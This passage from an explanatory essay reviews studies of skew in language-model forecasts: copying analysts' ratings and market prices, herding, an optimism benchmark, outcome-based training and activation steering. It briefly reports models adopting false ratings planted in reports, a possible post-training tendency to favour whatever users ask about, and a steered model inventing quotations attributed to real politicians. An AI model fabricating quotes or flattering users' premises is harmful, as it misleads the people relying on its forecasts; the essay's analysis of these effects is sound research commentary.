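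Restoring the rating raised GPT-5's agreement by only seven points. But there were few disagreements left to remove, and the rating eliminated more than half of them. (A few of these averages differ by one to three points from what the paper's results for each industry imply, but the pattern is the same.)

The false ratings are the best evidence of copying. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of the reports, so it could have matched the false rating by chance on at most that share. It matched on 33.5%, so one false sentence changed its answer on roughly a fifth of the reports. For Mistral 7B, the share was at least 39%. Gemma 7B matched no more false ratings than chance could explain, although true ratings moved it by ten points. It may have relied on the rating only when the rest of the report didn't contradict it. The average over all 19 models is 38%, although the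 paper reports about 30%.

Copying analysts' ratings made little difference to how well the leading models predicted share prices. Hu and Zhao sorted the companies by their later returns, counting about 30% as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. GPT-5 chose the right category for 33.0% of companies with the rating and 33.6% without it. Several smaller models scored about six points lower without the rating. But the analysts were right only 33% of the time, no better than choosing at random, and answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Because neither the analysts nor the models could predict the outcome, the test can't show how much copying reduces accuracy.

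It does show how a skew could spread. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish, but only 30% earned the bullish label. A model that follows the ratings adopts this optimism, and a model that reads only the reports largely does too. GPT-5 agreed with the analysts so often that it must have rated well over half of the companies bullish even without seeing the ratings.

### Adjusting the analysts' earnings forecasts

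In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the $2.00 example. They gave 13 open-weight models the section of American companies' quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and asked for the next quarter's earnings per share. In one format, the model wrote a forecast. In the other, it adjusted the analysts' average forecast by up to three dollars, with instructions to keep the adjustment near zero unless the filing contained strong evidence.

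The adjustment format raised the share of forecasts that fell between the lowest and highest analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also moved the forecasts further from actual earnings. Wang, Ji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between similarity to analysts' forecasts and accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show that trusting the consensus too much does harm. The models had the analysts' average in both formats, so the comparison is between two ways of asking for a forecast. A model that trusted the average completely would have adjusted it by zero and landed inside the range every time, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest values. Even in the adjustment format, about 40% of the forecasts fell outside the range.

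Some of those ranges must have been very narrow. If two analysts forecast 41 and 43 cents, a two-cent adjustment from their average is enough to leave the range. Still, the extra error more likely comes from bad adjustments than from the average itself. The strongest models' direct forecasts beat the median individual analyst on only 40 to 43% of filings, and an average of several analysts is usually more accurate than a typical one of them, so moving toward the average should have helped.

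The size of the extra error is unclear because the paper reports an increase of 10.798 in the average absolute error without giving a unit. The unit is very unlikely to be dollars. No adjustment could exceed three dollars, so the analysts' average would have had to miss by at least $7.80 more than the models' direct forecasts. Cents would be plausible, but only the direction of the change is usable.

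The models also differed more from one another in the adjustment format. When they wrote their own forecasts, each model's average position among the analysts was between the 37th and 49th percentiles. When they adjusted the same starting number, the averages ranged from the 30th to the 75th. Some models apparently tended to adjust downward and others upward, which would add a skew of their own to any skew in the consensus.

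### Market prices in the prompt

Some tests give models a market price along with a political question. ForecastBench does this on one of its two leaderboards, and its market questions have included whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties. The Forecasting Research Institute found that several models copied the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market price. They matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of all its forecasts were within half a percentage point of it.

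On these questions, the models would have done better to copy the market price. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own models with and without the price on 2,916 matched questions. Their typical Brier score, converted from the index that ForecastBench publishes, was about 0.235 without the price, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With the price it was about 0.102, still worse than the roughly 0.085 they would have scored by repeating it.

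This is the opposite of herding. In the regression above, a forecaster with larger squared errors than the consensus always has a slope below one half, so its departures from the consensus are at least twice as large as they should be. To do better, these models would have needed to follow the price more closely or have better reasons for disagreeing with it.

GPT-4.5 could still have done better than copying the price in its prompt. That price was ten days old and had a Brier score of 0.084. The price on the day of the forecast, which an agent with web access could have looked up, had a better score of 0.077.

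Dominus stresses that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. One anonymous entry was within half a point of the price on 67% of questions, but nobody has published what its prompt contained. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and good forecasters will give similar forecasts on those whatever they have read. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

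Prophet Arena puts current prices and recent news in every prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covers 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Because no model answered without the price, it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the accuracy came from it. But when GPT-5 disagreed with the market, betting on the side its forecast implied was underpriced returned an average of 94 cents per dollar. In the study of Russian advances in Ukraine, two of the three models would also have done better by repeating the current price.

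### Traders who ignored the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve repeated a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. The experiment measures herding more directly because the researchers know exactly what each trader knows.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and all earlier trades, and states what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. The computer then picks one trader to act and adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

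In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, a computer sets the price as if there were probably no news about the asset, so the price rises only slowly when people buy. Informed traders know that there is news and that almost all earlier trades came from other informed traders. After several purchases, the asset can be worth more than its price, even to a trader with a bad signal. Buying is then the profitable choice, though it counts as herding in this experiment because the trader disregards a private signal to follow the crowd.

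| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| First version: herded | 4.9% | 0% |
| Second version: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Second version: herded | 6.2% | 0% |
| Second version: herding was profitable | 39.5% | 36.6% |

(The shares of professionals who herded are partly estimates, because the original study didn't report them in this form.)

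The models herded less than the professionals, but in the second version this was a mistake. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and once done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would sell on a bad signal. This calculation leaves out the other traders entirely. Each purchase should multiply the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale should divide them by the same number. For a trader with a bad signal, the odds are

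$$2.26^{3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 4.9$$

to one. That makes the asset worth about 83, well above the price, and the trader should buy.

When Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to state when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Their average profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95, though part of the increase may have come from more frequent chances to herd profitably, which arose in 82% of decisions in those runs. The models could follow other traders when told to, but had not worked out on their own what could be learned from the earlier trades.

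The models' good judgement about their own signals also depended on the colours used. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. With red for good news and green for bad, this fell to 50.8%. In a quarter of decisions they did the opposite of what the signal implied, and in about 9% they herded.

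Other market experiments give conflicting results on how rational language model traders are, though they mostly test how models respond to past prices rather than to other traders' decisions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices in markets made up of models stayed close to the asset's true value, without human-style booms and crashes. The models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) instead expected recent price movements to continue, as human investors often do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) may explain the conflict, since it found that behaviour varied widely between models within a single experimental market.

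### Choosing songs by popularity

The strongest evidence of herding comes from a task that doesn't involve forecasting. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let participants download unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". In some worlds, participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and songs that happened to take an early lead tended to stay popular.

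Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated this with 13 models and 48 new songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). The agents were copies of one model, with personas that included favourite genres. Each agent chose four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about earlier choices, some saw how many recommendations each song had received ("weak influence"), and some saw these numbers with the most popular songs listed first ("strong influence").

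The researchers measured how far the recommendations moved from those of the agents who had chosen independently:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in a world with influence and $q_i$ its share in the independent world. On average, $D$ was about nine times as large as among humans with weak influence and four times as large with strong influence.

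These ratios exaggerate the difference, because $D$ grows faster than the shares change. If two songs have equal shares among independent agents, a change to 60–40 gives a $D$ of 0.020. A change to 80–20 is three times as large, but it gives a $D$ of 0.193, which is nearly ten times as large. A $D$ nine times the human figure may therefore mean that popularity shifted the recommendations about three times as much.

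People also recovered better from a misleading start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with influence, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The models showed no consistent improvement. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

More capable models were less susceptible to influence. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, had more than eight times the human divergence. The leading models of late 2026 might therefore herd less than most of the models tested, although even the more capable ones didn't reliably correct a bad start.

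The human comparison is rough. People in the original experiment listened to songs by real bands and sampled as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human results a qualitative benchmark. The larger problem for forecasting is that no later event can prove a song recommendation right or wrong, so the experiment can measure influence but not whether it was excessive.

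### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in who supplies the outside signal, how much evidence the model has of its own, and whether there is an outcome to score its answers against.

| Experiment | Source of the signal | Model's own evidence | Outcome to score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Zhao | The report's author | The report | Share returns | Often followed the rating |
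| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Average of analysts | Company filing | Reported earnings | Probably adjusted badly |
| Dominus | Prediction market | Training only | Actual events | Strayed too far from the price |
| Hansen and Lee | Earlier traders | A signal of known reliability | Value of the asset | Ignored other traders |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Copies of the same model | Titles, then lyrics | None | Followed popularity strongly |

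The quality of a model's own evidence probably explains much of how heavily it relies on others. In the trading experiment, the prompt gives the accuracy of the private signal, 70%, which the model can use in calculations, but it gives no such figure for the earlier trades. An agent choosing songs starts with little more than 48 titles, and a model answering ForecastBench's questions without the price or any news is close to guessing. Relying on others makes more sense in those two cases, and the models did so more.

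The false ratings don't fit this pattern, since one sentence changed many of the models' answers even though they had thousands of words of evidence. This may be because the rating appears to come from the person who wrote the analysis, so a model could treat it as the document's conclusion rather than as someone else's opinion.

A political question with a market price most resembles the ForecastBench test. If the model puts a weight of $w$ on the price, then

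$$\text{skew of the forecast} = w \times \text{market's skew} + (1 - w) \times \text{model's own skew}$$

Suppose the market is 3.5 points too high on Russian gains, the model's own forecasts are 5 points too low, and the weight $w$ on the market price is 0.9. The final forecast will be about 2.7 points too high. Most of that error comes from the market, and the model's own lean is barely visible. An audit that puts prices in the prompt can therefore miss a lean that would affect the forecast when a user asks about an event without a market.

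Nobody seems to have measured $w$ for political forecasts by changing the price a model is shown. A researcher could ask the same question with the real price, no price, and a price ten points higher or lower. If a ten-point change in the price moves the forecast by eight points, $w$ is 0.8. The changes should favour each party equally often, because the forecast might move eight points when the price shifts toward the Democrats but only four when it shifts toward the Republicans, a difference that an average over both directions would hide.

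## Do prompting and further training remove the skew, or create it?

Post-training can change a model's probabilities by tens of percentage points, and training on resolved questions usually makes its forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. Whether either kind of training adds or removes a partisan skew is unknown, because nobody appears to have reported these models' forecast errors by party. Telling a model to correct its own bias is much easier, but the published tests suggest it does little.

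Much of the evidence concerns the yes-tendency, although one recent benchmark calls it optimism.

### Measuring optimism with pairs of questions

Cho and Koshiyama built *OptimismBench* (2026) from 60 invented scenarios about matters such as exams, diets and new products, and tested 16 models from eight developers. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. One prompt asks for the probability that the student passes the exam, and another asks for the probability that the student does not. Each model's score, in percentage points, is the average over all scenarios of

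$$\text{score} = P_{\text{good}} - (100 - P_{\text{bad}})$$

Cho and Koshiyama call this number Skew, but "optimism score" is a safer name because the number compares two forecasts with each other, not with an outcome. They read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the sixteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

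However, the formula equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. It doesn't measure optimism, because an optimist's probabilities can add up to exactly 100, which gives a result of zero.

| Forecaster | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent optimist | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Coherent pessimist | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Overrates both events | 60% | 60% | +20 |
| Underrates both events | 40% | 40% | −20 |

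Suppose the true chance of success is $q$. The model adds $o$ points to good outcomes out of optimism and takes $o$ points from bad ones. It also adds $a$ points to whatever event the question names. Its score is then

$$(q + o + a) + (100 - q - o + a) - 100 = 2a$$

The optimism cancels out, which leaves twice the yes-tendency.

The paper's examples have this problem. The paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is −15, which counts as pessimism, although the model rates success almost five times as likely as failure. In another example, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and the paper calls the response pessimistic.

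Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this. They split the score into two components, the distances from 50% of the average probabilities for good and for bad outcomes, and find that GPT-5.4-mini's averages are both above 50%. They call this joint inflation rather than directional optimism, but still include the model in their headline count of 14 optimistic models. They also conclude that Sonnet judges risks almost accurately and underestimates opportunities. That conclusion assumes that the correct probabilities average 50%, which nobody can know for invented scenarios.

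The components do contain the information needed for a better measure. Averaging the good-outcome probability with 100 minus the bad-outcome one removes the yes-tendency, as it does for a pair of election questions. These are the results for the six models whose components the paper reports, from a pilot with five runs per question:

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Optimism score | Chance of a good outcome, corrected |
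|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the benchmark classes as optimistic, give good outcomes slightly lower probabilities than Sonnet, which it classes as pessimistic. The optimism scores differ by up to 21 points, but the corrected probabilities differ by only 5. Because all six models were tested on the same scenarios, readers can use the last column to rank them, but not to tell which model is right. Gaps of a point or two may be noise.

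The same arithmetic affects the benchmark's test of recommendations. Seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six had clearly negative scores, which Cho and Koshiyama read as caution, but a cautious adviser would rate the action low and the alternative high, and so score about zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6, so its two ratings added up to about 30 out of 100, and it recommended neither option.

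Still, the score does measure a stable trait. Its sign stayed the same when Cho and Koshiyama changed the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The score also varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model reported it, so the inflation arises only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

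None of this concerns parties directly. A tendency to answer yes looks like a partisan skew only if the questions name one side more often than the other. Even with a political version of the benchmark, detecting a partisan skew would require election results.

### What post-training changes

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with the assistants made from them. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. Since the two versions share a design and the first stage of training, any difference between them should come mainly from post-training.

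The optimism score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family. It rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. In the two remaining pairs, it rose by 53.5 points for a small Gemma model from Google and fell by 2.8 points for a Mistral model.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias. This is a fair reading of the Llama results, since three of the four models went from a negative score to a positive one. It is too strong for Qwen, because three of the five models kept their sign and a fourth went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is practically neutral. The smallest Qwen model, one of the three that kept their sign, moved further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4.

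It is also hard to get usable answers from base models. The two larger Llama base models gave them only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral one only 11%. Models from one family probably went through similar post-training, so the five Qwen pairs are not independent confirmations. But the Llama changes are so large that these problems seem unlikely to explain them all.

The explanation may be that Llama's post-training gave more weight to helpfulness and Qwen's to truthfulness, though Cho and Koshiyama offer this only as a hypothesis. This is a somewhat plausible explanation for a tendency to answer yes, because people who rate answers may prefer an assistant that takes their ideas seriously, and a model could learn from their ratings to give higher probabilities to whatever a user asks about.

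Post-training can therefore shift probabilities in ways its developers presumably didn't intend. It could also shift them toward a party, especially if the people rating the answers favor that party. Showing this would require the same comparison of base models and assistants, using questions about both parties and scoring the forecasts against results. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Telling a model to correct itself

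In another test, Cho and Koshiyama warned the model in the prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. GPT-5.4's average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% (rounded). They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's +10.0 score.

That comparison mixes two different quantities, so the warning's effect on the score is unclear. If the average covered both kinds of question, a fall of 3.6 points would lower the sum of the two probabilities, and therefore the score, by 7.2 points. But a starting average of 49.5% would then mean a starting score of −1 rather than +10, so the average must come from some other selection of answers.

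More fundamentally, the score in this test does not measure whether a model followed the warning. A model that followed it perfectly would lower its probabilities for good outcomes and raise those for bad ones by the same amount, leaving their sum and the score unchanged. A fall in the score means instead that the model has become less inclined to say "yes".

A broader test did use outcomes. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A control prompt simply asked for a probability, and 37 other prompts added an instruction or changed the wording. These are some of the estimated changes in the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements:

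| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Imagine 100 similar cases and count how often the event occurs | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring (clinging to an initial number) | +0.001 |
| Beware of round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

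The three warnings against known biases did not significantly improve the forecasts. In the main analysis, only the last two instructions in the table differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. The first two instructions helped significantly in a simpler analysis, so they may have a small benefit.

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising instructions, added prompts from other sources and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of these 18 longer prompts improved accuracy after correction for the number of tests. One prompt that superforecasters had written for an earlier study worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

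Those prompts did change the general level of the forecasts. The superforecasters' prompt produced an average forecast of 50%, while a prompt that combined the first two instructions in the table produced an average of 38.4% on the same questions. Because wording alone can shift the average by more than ten percentage points, a researcher who compares two models' political forecasts should use the same prompt for both.

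None of the prompts mentioned politics. A warning such as "you tend to favour Democrats" would also require the model to estimate the size of its lean. If it leans 2 points toward the Democrats and corrects by 6, it ends up leaning 4 points toward the Republicans. The evidence from 2024 and 2026 conflicts on which way models lean. Where someone has measured the lean, subtracting it from the finished forecasts, as in the factor model, avoids relying on the model's own estimate.

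### Rewarding forecasts that come true

Instead of asking for better forecasts, a developer can train a model on resolved questions and reward it according to its Brier score. In principle this reduces any skew. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the model forecasts $q + \delta$, its expected squared error is

$$q(1-q) + \delta^2$$

The first term comes from chance, and the second is the penalty for being wrong by $\delta$. The penalty is the same whichever party the error favours, and it is zero only when $\delta$ is zero. A scoring rule that gives the best expected score to the true probability is called proper.

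The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several forecasts for one question, a program scores each against the outcome, and training makes the better-than-average forecasts more likely. Suppose a race is really even, and a model that leans toward the Democrats gives the Democrat chances of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% in four attempts. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the average of the four.

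| Forecast for the Democrat | If the Democrat wins | If the Democrat loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.066 | +0.084 | +0.009 |
| 55% | −0.019 | +0.031 | +0.006 |
| 60% | +0.024 | −0.026 | −0.001 |
| 65% | +0.061 | −0.089 | −0.014 |

Over many even races, a 50% forecast gets the highest average reward. But each single result has a much stronger effect than the average, and every Democratic win gives the highest reward to the forecasts that lean furthest toward the Democrats. The skew shrinks only if the training questions include enough independent results for luck to average out.

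An earlier approach trained the model to imitate selected good forecasts. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model produce 73,632 pieces of reasoning about past questions. They kept 13,253 of these, each with a forecast that had a better Brier score than the human crowd's and was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's forecast. They also averaged each target forecast with the crowd's, so if the two were weighted equally, no target could be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast. This discouraged wild forecasts, but a model trained this way would also inherit most of any skew in the crowd.

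In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model directly on the reward. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 software-generated ones, presenting each question once, in chronological order. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. Its calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089 before training.

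The standard version of the training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that question, so it penalises a disastrous forecast little more than a slightly bad one. With that version, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%. This kind of overconfidence can look like a partisan lean when one party is usually the favourite.

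A later model from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, learned from 5,120 questions generated from news reports. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), this training lowered its Brier score on 293 separate Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also let the model search the web during training, so the reward could influence what it searched for. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and the average number of searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

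Afifi and colleagues also report that their small model beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256. The difference is negligible, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would normally get by answering 50% every time. The calibration gain is more convincing. But training how a model searches could create a new kind of skew, since a model rewarded mainly during a year when one party did well might learn to favour sources that were more optimistic about that party.

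### What the training corrects

The study most informative about bias is *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). It trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b separately with each of five proper scoring rules and estimated where the improvement came from. Training with the Brier score as the reward lowered the model's Brier score on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165.

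More than half of that gain came from reducing what the study calls bias, a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Reducing bias lowered the Brier score by 5.75% of its original value, or about 0.011, which is roughly how much forecasting ten points too high on every question would add to the score. Better use of information lowered it by 3.7%, and less random variation by 0.4%.

Only 27% of the training questions had resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, so training probably taught the model mainly to give lower probabilities. That improved its forecasts on the test questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". On a set of two-candidate races, where half of all "will this candidate win?" questions resolve "yes", the same tendency could make its forecasts too low. According to the study, the results may depend on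 how often the events happen.

Training on outcomes can therefore remove a strong tendency to predict "yes", or replace it with a tendency to predict "no". The study doesn't show how this training affects partisan skew, because the "bias" it measures has nothing to do with party.

### Learning the luck of one election

A proper scoring rule rewards the right probabilities only on average over many independent outcomes. If all the training questions come from one period, the model can learn that period's surprises as if they were general patterns.

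Suppose a model is 5 points too favourable to the Democrats, and it trains on an election in which their share of races won is 8 percentage points lower than a perfect forecaster would have expected. Its forecasts for Democrats are then 13 points above the results on average. Lowering every Democrat's chances by 13 points gives the best Brier score on those questions, so thorough training would do that. The model would then lean 8 points toward the Republicans instead of 5 toward the Democrats.

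More races from the same election don't solve this problem, because the same surprise affects all of them. A model that learned from the swing states of 2024 to favour Republicans in close races would have done badly in the toss-up Senate races of 2026.

*Future-as-Label* used training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and test forecasts dated from February 2025 onward. This order prevents leakage, but the training period contained one American presidential election, and the test began after the winner had taken office. If political outcomes keep favoring the same side, a lean that the model learned in training will improve its test score, and the error will become visible only when that changes.

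Training on economic questions from only one party's time in government causes a related problem. A model that shared the Republican economists' beliefs would make its partisan errors mainly under Republican presidents, so training on questions from a Democratic presidency would hardly correct them. Training on questions from a Republican presidency might teach the model to lower all its growth forecasts, and it could keep doing so under the next Democratic president.

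Training on a constantly renewed supply of questions would help reduce the skew. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as they resolve, and notes that earlier systems did not combine live questions, web search and rewards based on outcomes. Over many years, such a system would train on wins and losses for both parties. In the short run it could increase the skew, because a model that always learns from the latest results may keep adjusting to whichever party has just done well.

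### A model trained on one president

Lightning Rod Labs' *Trump-Forecaster* is the clearest case of training on one side of politics. The company generated 2,108 questions from news articles found with five search queries, and trained gpt-oss-120b to predict the Trump administration's actions. One question was whether Trump would impose 25% tariffs on all Canadian goods by 1 February 2025.

The company's own results cover 682 questions that it held back from training. The calibration errors and Brier scores, with and without news articles in the prompt, were:

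| Model | Calibration error, with news | Brier score, with news | Calibration error, no news | Brier score, no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump-Forecaster | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.164 | 0.242 |
| GPT-5 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.258 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.260 |

In *Political Event Forecasting*, the company presents this as 13 to 14% better calibration than GPT-5. The improvement over the untrained model is more impressive than the lead over GPT-5, because calibration error is noisy. On 682 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.04 by chance, so a difference of 0.012 between two models is small. Without news, all three models did worse than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

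The main difficulty in measuring partisan skew is choosing the questions. If they are all about whether the Trump administration will do something, a model that overestimates Trump's success will make the same errors as one that answers "yes" too often. For many questions, it is also unclear which party's bias an answer would reflect. A Democrat might expect tariffs because they fear them, and a Republican because they want them.

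Lightning Rod Labs doesn't report errors by party, and neither do the other studies of training on outcomes. It could check for a partisan difference by giving the trained and untrained models matching questions about actions by Democratic governors or by the Biden administration. Governors are the more practical choice, because the Biden questions would have to resolve after the models' training data ended, which rules out most current models. Forecasts for both parties would fall if training had taught the model that politicians usually fail to act by a deadline, but only the forecasts about Trump or Republicans would fall if it had taught the model something about them in particular.

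### Training against a measured bias

The competition winner who proposed inferring political charges from forecasting errors also suggested using the result in training. A developer would first measure a model's bias from its errors on charged questions, then train the model to remove it. The Brier score treats skew as one small part of the total error, whereas this approach would target it directly. A simple version could minimise

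$$\text{Brier score} + \lambda\,\hat\beta^2$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the skew from the regression on political charge and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise it. If every question has a charge of +1 or −1, setting $\lambda$ to 9 would make a skew cost ten times as much as it does in the Brier score alone.

The penalty's effectiveness depends on how accurately $\hat\beta$ measures the skew, though. If $\hat\beta$ comes from one election, it includes that election's surprise, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the model fit that surprise more closely. Measuring $\hat\beta$ against market prices reduces the noise, but training then moves the model toward any lean in the market.

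A commenter raised a different objection, that much political disagreement concerns values rather than predictions. People can agree about what a policy will do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The author accepted this and gave income inequality as an example. On this view, a model without political bias could not determine whether inequality is good or bad in itself, but it should correctly describe its effects on economic growth and crime.

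Even that claim goes beyond what resolved questions can support. Next year's crime figures will show whether a forecast of the crime rate was right, but no event will show what the rate would have been with less inequality, so a model could forecast crime accurately in every city and still give a partisan account of what causes it.

It is much easier to train a model not to give Democratic and Republican users different chances for the same candidate. A developer can penalise the difference between the two answers without waiting for the election or knowing the true probability. This would make the forecasts consistent between users, but they might still be skewed.

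### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal processing while it writes, without further training. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each of the model's 32 layers represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam collected these lists for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and looked for a weighted combination of the numbers, called a direction, that would separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

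Given one random tweet from each party, such a direction at the eighteenth layer ranked the two correctly about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64% of the time, so the model held more partisan information internally than its answers showed.

Tam then had the model complete 150 unfinished political sentences with this direction removed or strengthened toward one party. For "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model described a supposed study of benefits for 41 million workers when pushed left, and a supposed study of a $1,200 yearly cost to the average family when pushed right. In other completions, the model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and doctors.

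Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The text still included the conservative argument that Medicare for All is a step backward for patient care, and still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that the partisan information may occupy more than one direction, or may reappear in later layers.

The experiment changed the positions and wording of the model's text, but Tam did not ask for probabilities or compare anything with outcomes. The $1,200 figure shows that steering can affect numbers, but it is an estimate within an argument, not a forecast that can be checked against an event. To test forecasts, a researcher could ask the model for both candidates' chances in a large set of races, with the direction intact, removed and strengthened each way. If the model's estimates of the Democrats' chances changed, that would show that the direction affects forecasts,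 even before any votes were counted.

Removing information about a candidate's party might still be a poor remedy, because party is useful evidence. A forecaster who could not tell a Democrat from a Republican would greatly overestimate the Democrat's chances in Alabama and underestimate them just as badly in Massachusetts. Those errors could cancel, so the measured skew would fall to zero while the forecasts became much worse. Anyone who tries this should report the Brier score alongside the skew.

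## Does averaging many forecasts remove the skew?

Averaging removes a skew only to the extent that the forecasters lean in opposite directions. If they all lean the same way, the average does too, however many forecasts it includes. It will still usually be more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Several recent studies measure how much accuracy language models gain from averaging, but none appears to report whether the combined forecasts favour a party.

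### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose each of $n$ forecasters gives the true chance of a Democratic win, plus a bias of $b$ points that they all share, plus a mistake of their own. The mistakes average zero over many questions and have a standard deviation of $s$, and any two forecasters' mistakes have a correlation of $r$. Averaging leaves $b$ as it was. The average mistake has a variance of

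$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\right] = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

because there are $n$ forecasters and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of them. The expected squared distance between the average forecast and the true chance is therefore

$$b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

With a bias of 6 points, a spread of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, the results are:

| Forecasts averaged | Skew | Expected squared error | Share due to the skew |
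|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 136 | 26% |
| 4 | +6 | 106 | 34% |
| 16 | +6 | 98.5 | 37% |
| No limit | +6 | 96 | 38% |

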